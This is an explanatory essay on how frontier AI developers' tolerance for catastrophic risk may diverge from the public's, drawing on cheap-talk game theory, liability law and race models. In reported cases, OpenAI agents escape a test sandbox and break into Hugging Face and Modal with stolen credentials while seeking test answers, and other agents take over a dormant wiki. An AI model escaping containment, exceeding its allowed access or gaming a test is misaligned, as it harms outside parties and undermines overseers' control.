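# Where frontier AI developers' interests in avoiding catastrophe diverge from the public's

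## What a gap between developers' and the public's interests means, and why its size matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google DeepMind (Gemini). The heads of all three have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and all three companies are working to build it. Nobody at these firms gains from extinction, but developers and the public can both want to avoid disaster and still differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of something else. A developer may take a risk that most people, given the same facts, would refuse, or release a model in spring when most people would have waited until autumn for more tests.

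The size of this gap matters because outsiders learn about the danger mostly from the developers. A company whose interests match the public's has no reason to distort what it says about the danger, so people can trust its reassurances. The more those interests diverge, the weaker the same reassurances are as evidence of safety.

A safety statement is any public claim by a developer about the danger of its systems or the precautions it will take. It can be a chief executive's remark in an interview, the test results released with a new model, or a safety framework, which explains how a company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a current example of such a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42, so the practice extends well beyond the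 three best-known firms.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires some frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The requirements apply to frontier developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

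### Why outsiders depend on what developers tell them

Developers hold nearly all the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven sources of imbalance between a developer and anyone seeking evidence from it. The developer has the model, which is very expensive to replicate. It also has the training data, the logs of how the system behaves in use, and the computing power and software tools to analyse them.

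The imbalance is greatest for models used inside the company. Developers use their strongest systems to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next generation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public are poorly placed to judge the risks of this use because they cannot see it. Californian law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Neither that law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what a company should reveal about internal use. Outsiders know that Anthropic's staff had an average fourfold productivity gain from a model named Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose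 to publish the figure. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks, but only Anthropic could give him access to the systems he tested.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could copy research methods, attackers could use a description of the safeguards to get around them, and news that a rival has shifted computing power towards automated research could speed up the race. They think developers could address most of these worries by publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted auditors. A developer may also want to avoid the embarrassment of showing how little human review its models get, which is harder to address.

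In one 2026 example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published what they found. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and they kept it quiet, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), while executives dealt with the fallout from another incident, in which OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

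OpenAI replied, fairly, that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI) found in training, testing or use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the European code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. California's law has a similar gap, since a loss of control over a model is reportable under that heading only if it causes death or injury. So it is unclear whether any rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident sooner. Still, the researchers could reconstruct what happened only because the agents had left traces on a public website, and they would have had nothing to work from if it had happened inside the company's own network.

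### What a listener can learn from a biased expert

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn in this position. In their model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", which means that sending it doesn't itself make the speaker worse off or commit the speaker to anything.

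Suppose the speaker is a developer that knows the danger θ of a new system, a number between 0 and 1. The listener is the public, which knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The public chooses a level of caution, also between 0 and 1, which could represent delays, testing requirements and restrictions on use. The public wants caution equal to θ, while the developer wants θ − b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the caution it gets and the caution it wanted. The *sender bias*, b, is the gap between the action the speaker wants and the action the listener would want if it knew what the speaker knows. If b = 0.05 and the danger is 0.60, the public would want caution of 0.60 and the developer 0.55.

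Even a disagreement this small makes full honesty unstable. Suppose the developer always reported θ exactly and the public believed it. At a danger of 0.60, the developer could report 0.55 and get the caution it prefers, and it would be tempted to understate the danger in the same way at almost every level. The public would catch on and add 0.05 to whatever it heard. The developer would then have to subtract 0.10 to get its way, so no reporting rule that reveals the exact danger is stable.

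Limiting a developer to a few words, each covering a wide range of danger, can keep its reports honest. The developer can no longer understate the danger slightly, because it would have to choose the next word down, and that may lower caution more than even the developer wants.

How many words survive depends on b. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the algebra for a speaker who wants a higher action than the listener does, and a developer that wants less caution is the mirror image. On hearing a word, the public picks the midpoint of the range it covers. At the boundary t between two ranges the developer must be indifferent between the two words, so its preferred caution, t − b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little rearranging shows that each range must then be longer than the one above it by 4b. If the topmost range has length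 ℓ and there are N ranges, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be greater than zero, N words can survive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, three words pass the test (the left side is 0.6) and four fail (1.2). The wording of the messages below is arbitrary.

| Message | Danger it covers | Caution the public chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
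| "Serious" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "Extreme" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

When the danger is 0.60, the developer wants a caution level of 0.55. Reporting "serious" leads to caution of 0.70, which is 0.15 too high for the developer, and reporting "low" leads to 0.27, which is 0.28 too low. The developer therefore truthfully reports "serious", because that brings caution closer to the level it wants.

The most reassuring statement is also the least precise. A developer that wants less caution has no motive to exaggerate the danger, so the public can infer a fairly narrow range of danger from an alarming statement. A calm statement could come from a developer whose system is harmless or from one whose system is just past the middle of the danger scale, and the public cannot tell which. As the gap b grows, the range covered by the calm statement expands until it takes in the whole scale.

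| Sender bias b | Messages that survive | Danger behind the most reassuring one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 to 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0 to 0.65 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0 to 0.74 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At b = 0.25, the developer cannot credibly use even two distinct words, so a sensible public learns nothing from its statements, however many it issues. Economists call this babbling. The tables show the best case, but babbling can also occur at smaller values of b, because a public that ignores everything gives the developer no reason to choose its words with care.

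In the best case with b = 0.05, the three words still cut the public's average loss from 0.083, its level with no information, to 0.016. The developer's own average loss is about 0.018. If the developer could bind itself to report θ exactly, its loss would fall to 0.0025, because the public's choice would then always differ from the caution the developer prefers by just 0.05. The public's mistrust therefore hurts the developer too, which gives it a selfish reason to want outside checks on what it says.

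The link between interests and information holds beyond these particular numbers. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly broad assumptions, the speaker reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, they also proved that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and confirmed that the theorem is right.

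### How literally to take the model

The exact cut-offs are less trustworthy than the general pattern. They depend on the assumption that b stays the same at every level of danger. If the bias shrank as danger grew, the gravest warnings would be more informative. People can also reveal more than the theory's maximum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a laboratory test by Cai and Wang in which speakers did so, although they passed on less as interests diverged, as predicted. In their own experiment, four language models played the speaker over 12,000 messages and conveyed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the theory's best case. The models mostly gave something close to the true number plus a steady exaggeration, which an alert listener could subtract. A company with lawyers and a communications department may not behave like a volunteer in a laboratory.

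Real safety statements are also not pure cheap talk. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This makes lying riskier, but it does much less to deter the vagueness that the model predicts, since a developer can truthfully report "low" when the danger is 0.50.

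A different family of economic models fits audited facts better. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists since the early 1980s have also studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they reveal. Developers can also send costly signals, which a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. A public commitment to test every AI model can be a costly signal if breaking it would harm the developer in one of these ways.

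The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for containing "no commitments, only statements of intent." If that is right, the framework has moved back towards cheap talk (statements that don't bind the speaker), and its value to an outsider again depends on how closely Anthropic's interests match the outsider's.

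The model also overstates the public's control by assuming that the public sets the level of caution. In practice, the developer makes most of those choices, and the public acts slowly, through legislators, regulators, courts and customers. A developer's bias therefore does harm through both what the developer tells people and what it does while they are still deciding.

### Tolerated risk, a gap one can try to measure

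Nobody can look up b in a company's accounts. A more practical quantity is the *tolerated risk*, p\*: the highest probability of catastrophe at which an actor would still choose to go ahead. Suppose going ahead brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with holding back. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected result is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive as long as p is below

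p\* = G/(G + L).

If the public gains 1 from success and loses 99 from catastrophe, it would tolerate a risk of catastrophe of up to 1/100, or 1%. This limit depends only on the ratio between the gain and the loss. A developer that gained three times as much from success but lost the same amount from catastrophe would tolerate up to 3/102, or about 2.9%.

Any such figure applies only to a particular kind of catastrophe. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A society might accept a far higher chance of such an incident than of extinction, so a company's claim that a risk is "acceptable" means little unless the company says which one it means.

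Tolerated risk, p\*, and sender bias, b, are on different scales. The bias measures a difference in desired caution that is present at every level of danger, whereas two actors with different values of p\* disagree only when the risk falls between those values. If a developer tolerates a 3% risk and the public tolerates 1%, both would go ahead at 0.1% and both would stop at 20%. They would disagree only between 1% and 3%, so the difference in their tolerated risk does not mean that b is 0.02.

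That band can be enough to make the developer's advice unreliable for the public, though. If only the developer knows the risk and it advises either going ahead or stopping, it will advise going ahead whenever the risk is under 3%. If all values below 3% are equally likely, the average risk when it gives that advice is 1.5%, so a public that tolerates 1% should refuse. If the developer's limit were 2%, the average would be 1%, which the public could just accept. Under this assumption, the public should consider following a go-ahead only if the developer's tolerated risk is at most twice its own. If most new systems carry almost no risk, the public could safely follow a developer with a much higher limit.

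### Interests, honesty, knowledge and belief

The gap between developers' and the public's interests is the difference that would remain if both knew the same facts and drew the same conclusions from them.

A gap between developers' and the public's interests does not imply dishonesty. In the worked example, the developer never lies, yet the public still ends up poorly informed. The commentary on Anthropic's framework complains about lost commitments but adds that none of this means Anthropic does not care about safety. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* is harsher, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of deliberately making vague statements about risks and benefits to please opposing audiences at once. That may be so, but vague statements are weak evidence of a plan to deceive, because a sincere speaker with a moderate bias would make them too.

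A gap in interests also differs from a gap in knowledge. A developer's statements are valuable because it has information that others lack, and if the gap in interests, b, were zero, it could simply pass that information on. Audits and researcher access reduce the gap in knowledge but do not change interests. Developers also do not know everything about their own systems, so a false reassurance may be an honest mistake. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that even developers who earnestly tried would be unlikely to find every important flaw, and it argues that policy should not rely solely on what they report.

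Differences in belief are the hardest to tell apart from differences in interest. Suppose two people both tolerate a risk of up to 1%. One thinks the next model carries a 0.5% risk and wants to proceed, while the other thinks it carries a 5% risk and wants to stop. Their interests are identical, but to an outsider the first looks just like someone who thinks the risk is 5% and accepts it. When a developer goes ahead, an outsider can infer only that its estimate of the risk is below the level it tolerates, not what either number is. Interests can also influence beliefs, since it is comfortable to think that one's own product is safe.

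The weeks of silence about the German wiki fit any of these accounts. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a second scandal while handling the first, sincerely judged the episode minor, or still been working out what had happened. The silence alone is not enough to tell which is true, so measuring the gap requires evidence about what developers stand to gain and lose and how they act when the stakes change.

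"The public" is also a simplification. A patient who may die before a slower route leads to a cure has more to gain from speed than a healthy twenty-year-old does. Someone who owns shares in AI companies has different stakes from someone whose job the technology threatens. People in countries without a frontier developer share the danger but have little say over it, and future generations have none. The public's p\* is at best a summary of many different limits, and a developer's limit may be closer to some citizens' limits than those are to one another. A company's investors, executives and safety researchers can also want different things.

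With those reservations, five things could lead a developer to choose differently than the public would: the private rewards of winning, the belief that a less careful rival would build the same technology anyway, a greater tolerance for risk, a different weight placed on the future, and commercial deadlines.

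## How far a shared wish to survive aligns the two sides

The people who build frontier AI would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and their shares in AI companies would be worthless. This is the best reason to think that developers' interests are close to the public's, and it holds even where no law or regulator applies.

### The argument from shared fate

Matthew Barnett made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). The essay is about the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. Sharpe thinks companies are stuck in a coordination problem, where all of them might prefer to slow down but none will do it alone.

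Barnett disagreed. An AI that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors behind it, whereas a factory that dumps waste into a river keeps the profit while people downstream suffer. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also reach nearly everyone, whichever company finished first. A company acting in its own interest therefore already weighs much of what society would want it to. Barnett argued that companies that still hurry do so because they think the risk is lower, or growth more valuable, than their critics do.

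Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a one-time chance of extinction. Because the model assumes that the planner counts everybody's gains and losses, it can show what trade-off a society should accept, but not that companies would accept the same one.

A stronger version of the argument does not depend on a planner. Even an entirely selfish engineer would tolerate the same risk, p\*, as the public, because the number of people drops out of the calculation. If each person stands to gain 1 from success and lose 99 from extinction, as in the earlier example, the limit for N people is N/(N + 99N), which is 1% whether N is one or eight billion. A developer with a few thousand staff is therefore not necessarily taking too much risk just because it is risking eight billion lives.

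A shared wish to survive aligns the two sides only if the engineer's stakes are typical. An engineer with valuable shares gains more than most people from success, so tolerates more risk. The losses can differ as well. Suppose the public also cares about the people who will never be born if humanity dies out, and puts that loss at 900 for each person now alive. The highest risk the public would accept then falls to 1/1,000, or 0.1%, while the selfish engineer's limit stays at 1%.

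The public may not care that much about later generations. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for speed on benefits to the billions of people alive today, and says that almost nobody considers the next billions of years when making other kinds of decisions. If most voters think the same way, this part of the gap is small.

Carl Shulman, replying to Barnett on the forum, agreed that most AI companies think the benefits exceed the costs, and that even leaders who see a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe wouldn't want a permanent ban. But he argued that when rivals are taking risks too, a company counts only the risk it adds to theirs, because "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way".

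Suppose that rivals' work already carries a 10% chance of extinction, and that a company could take the lead by cutting its tests short, which would raise the total to 11%. Its leaders weigh the lead against one extra percentage point of risk. If they go ahead and four rivals then do the same in turn, the total reaches 15%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted in one step. Shulman adds that people tend to think their competitors are at least as dangerous as they are themselves, which makes each step easier to justify. In Tan's economic model of an AI race, too, the risk of a disaster that would ruin every competitor does not slow them down.

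Barnett conceded that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that competition speeds up development. But Barnett doubted that competition makes the present pace much faster than the best one for society. The disagreement is therefore about how far competition pushes companies towards more risk.

Fear of dying also restrains only people who believe in the danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Some insiders do take the threat to their own lives seriously, but if the most worried people leave, those who remain will on average see less risk or tolerate more of it.

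### A disagreement that shrinks as the danger grows

In the constant-bias model, the developer wants less caution than the public does, by the same amount whether its system is nearly harmless or almost sure to kill everyone. That is implausible because the developer's own staff would die too. A developer might want far fewer tests than the public does for a fairly safe system and still agree that nobody should switch on a deadly one.

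A small change to the model captures this. The public still wants caution equal to the danger, θ, but the developer now wants 1 − k(1 − θ), where k is a number above 1. The difference between them is (k − 1)(1 − θ). With k = 1.25, the developer wants caution of 0.375 at a danger of 0.5, which is 0.125 less than the public wants. At a danger of 0.9 it wants 0.875, only 0.025 less. They agree completely only at θ = 1, when catastrophe is certain. (Below a danger of 0.2 the developer wants less than zero caution, which could stand for subsidies.)

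It is easier to find the messages by working with safety, s = 1 − θ. The public wants to relax its caution by s and the developer wants to relax it by ks. Take three neighbouring boundaries between messages, r, s and t, from safest to most dangerous. As in the constant-bias model, the developer's preferred choice at the boundary s, which is now ks, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges that meet there, (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2:

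ks = (r + 2s + t)/4, so r + t = (4k − 2)s.

Now suppose that each boundary is the previous one multiplied by the same number, λ, which is below 1. Then r = s/λ and t = λs, and dividing by s gives

λ + 1/λ = 4k − 2.

Starting from complete safety (s = 1), the boundaries fall at λ, λ², λ³ and so on. In terms of danger, the i-th boundary is at 1 − λ^i. For k = 1.25, the right-hand side is 3 and λ is about 0.38.

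| Message | Danger it covers | Caution the public chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0 to 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5 onwards | ever narrower ranges up to 1 | approaching 1 |

In this best case, the developer can send an unlimited number of distinct messages, and they become more precise as catastrophe nears certainty. A developer with a constant bias of 0.125, which is the average disagreement here, could send only two, and the less alarming one would cover every level of danger from 0 to 0.75. The public's average loss would be 0.036, compared with 0.021 when the disagreement shrinks with danger and 0.083 with no information. So shared fate makes the developer's statements more useful even when the two sides disagree as much on average.

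But most of the extra precision comes at high levels of danger. The calmest message still covers 62% of the scale, and with k = 2 it would cover 83%. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance of AI-caused catastrophe, and a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median answer for an extinction-level event was 5%. If we take θ to be the probability of such a disaster, all these figures fall within the calmest message. The developer could credibly distinguish a 70% danger from a 90% one, but not 5% from 25%, and the current debate is mostly about the lower numbers.

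This is an illustration, and nobody has measured k. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) analyses biases that vary with the facts, but nothing in economic theory requires developers' bias to shrink in a straight line or vanish when the danger is greatest. If Shulman is right, it might persist even then, because a developer convinced that a rival is about to kill everyone anyway may see little point in being cautious. There is also no reason for the bias to disappear for disasters that the developer would survive.

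### Harm that falls on outsiders

Many catastrophes would spare the developer's staff and mostly harm other people. A pandemic started with AI's help might kill engineers at about the same rate as anyone else, but an attack on a distant country's power grid or hospitals would barely affect them. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an *externality*. When most of the harm falls on others, the developer's wish to survive does little to protect the public, and the developer needs some other reason to care about outsiders, such as conscience, reputation or the law.

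The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is a small example. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

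Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but then its reassurance left out the people who had been harmed. The models also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI stood to learn from the test, while these outsiders bore part of its risk without agreeing to it.

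OpenAI was also harmed, as its agents compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and California sued it on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models in testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

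According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards, among other steps (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

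Even if a court accepts all these allegations, they won't show how much of the failure came from OpenAI's interests. If OpenAI did fail to notice its agents escaping, it may have been willing to expose outsiders to the risk, or it may simply have misjudged how good its sandbox was. The case is better evidence of who gets hurt when a test goes wrong than of OpenAI's motives.

The case also suggests how much of the cost the law might make the developer bear. California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they could total $5 billion.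 Court orders that slowed OpenAI's research could also cost it far more than $400,000.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

In principle, liability law can close the gap for this kind of harm. If a developer had to pay for all the damage it caused, it would weigh outsiders' losses like its own. But a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full "judgment-proof". In the classic economic analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance. Insurance is less attractive to them because much of what it covers is loss they would never have had to pay.

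This is a serious problem for AI because the possible damage is so large. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer able to pay $1 trillion could cover all the damage from Katrina but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic. A safety measure that cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in a thousand would be worth $16 billion to society but only $1 billion to that developer, whose losses stop at $1 trillion. If the measure cost $5 billion, the public would want it, but a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

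Insurance could help, because insurers would have money at stake and could charge careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before going public, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause, as *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports.

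Sellers also reports that Anthropic has granted uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. These move some risk back to the developer, but they protect only those who hold them, and only as long as the company can pay. They don't protect people who have no contract with Anthropic, such as a patient whose hospital loses power.

Besides discussing insurance, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. In passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it also admitted that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them, and said that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone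 develop chemical or biological weapons.

A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so a false statement there is riskier than one in an interview. But the threat of lawsuits also gives a company reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors can hardly complain later about a risk they had read about. A prospectus may therefore be biased towards too much warning, the opposite of the bias in the cheap-talk model. The warnings confirm that Anthropic takes catastrophe seriously enough to put it in a legal document, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

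Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing treats disasters as possible losses for Anthropic and its shareholders. The risk section takes up about 30% of the filing but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm to other people.

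Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. This could make Anthropic's decisions more cautious than its shareholders would like. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't fix how much weight each one gets, so an outsider can't work out from Anthropic's charter how much risk the company tolerates.

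### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making the whole industry liable. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, judged by a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

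Suppose five developers could each pay $1 trillion. Victims of a $16 trillion disaster could then collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The developer that caused it would still lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its direct incentive to take care would not improve. But the other four would now have reason to press it to be careful, because they would have $4 trillion at stake in its behaviour. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, share tools for keeping AI under control, and agree on safety practices and outside audits. They might also insure each other and charge the riskier companies more, as some large law firms already do.

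The obvious worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But Friedman warns that bankrupting a developer might interrupt important safety work, or let a less scrupulous company hire its staff and buy its technology. The law could instead make rivals pay whatever exceeds a fixed sum and treat their payments as loans to the responsible company.

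Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little force if courts rarely find developers liable. Rivals would also need to see inside each other's companies to monitor them well, and developers are reluctant to reveal their methods even to the public. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a large, careful developer might pay more than a small, reckless one. The industry's combined wealth is also far less than the worst losses in this example, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

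In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. He argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a company can pay for, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. If an escape by AI agents carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $16 trillion disaster, for example, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion, which the developer could pay while still solvent. The proposal's weak point is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, using evidence held mostly by the developer.

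### Catastrophes that someone wins

Some catastrophes would benefit the people who caused them. A small group that controlled far more capable AI than anyone else might use it to dominate an economy or a government. Anthropic warns of a version of this risk in its prospectus, where it says that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries in ways that harm society.

The shared-fate argument fails completely for people who would end up in charge after a takeover and lose nothing by it. In the formula for tolerated risk, G/(G + L), their L is zero, so their limit is 100%, however low the public's limit is. If they would prefer the takeover to holding back, no probability of it would give them a reason to stop.

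Few people at a developer would be in that position. Most engineers would lose their political freedom along with everyone else, which gives them a selfish reason to refuse to help. Their refusal is a check only while the leaders need their work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. As AI takes over more of that work, leaders may find it easier to proceed without staff who refuse.

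A developer's leaders may also sincerely see winning the race to AGI as protection against someone else winning it. Shulman says that Elon Musk founded and funded OpenAI in large part because he feared what Google's leaders would do with power over AGI. A leader who thinks this way wants to prevent a concentration of power and has a strong reason to build AGI first.

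## The private value of winning

A developer that builds AGI first gains things it would not get if a rival built it first. Its shares become more valuable, it controls a powerful technology, its people gain standing, and its leaders can shape what happens next according to their own values. The *private prize*, W, is the value of these gains to the developer. W excludes benefits that would reach everyone whichever company won.

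In the running example, an ordinary person stood to gain 1 or lose 99. A developer gains 1 + W from its own success and has the same 99 to lose, so its limit is

p\* = (1 + W)/(100 + W).

With W = 4, the developer's limit is 5/104, or about 4.8%, compared with the public's 1%. If small risks are all equally likely, the public could still rely on a developer whose limit is up to twice the public's, which here means a W of no more than about 1.

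### Trading safety for speed

The formula for p\* compares a developer going ahead with nobody going ahead. In a race, a developer may instead compare winning with losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team. When μ is small, teams have similar abilities, so reducing safety can decide who wins.

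A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or *enmity*, measures how bad a rival's win is compared with disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the private prize, W, as a fraction of the gap between the developer's best and worst outcomes. A developer with W = 4 gets 5 if it wins, 1 if a rival does and −99 in a catastrophe, so its enmity is 4/104, or about 0.04.

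Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, since only AI that works is worth anything, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if that team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

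s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions as enmity grows and as more teams join.

If every team knows every other team's ability, safety depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can't go above that level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. In a close race, this limit may be near zero.

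With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |
| 0.04 (W = 4) | Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| 0.04 (W = 4) | Everyone's ability | 4% | 9% |

The percentages depend on the choice of μ and are not forecasts. In the last row, even with a modest prize (W = 4), five developers who can see one another's progress run a 9% risk of disaster, nearly twice the 4.8% that each would accept if it alone could decide.

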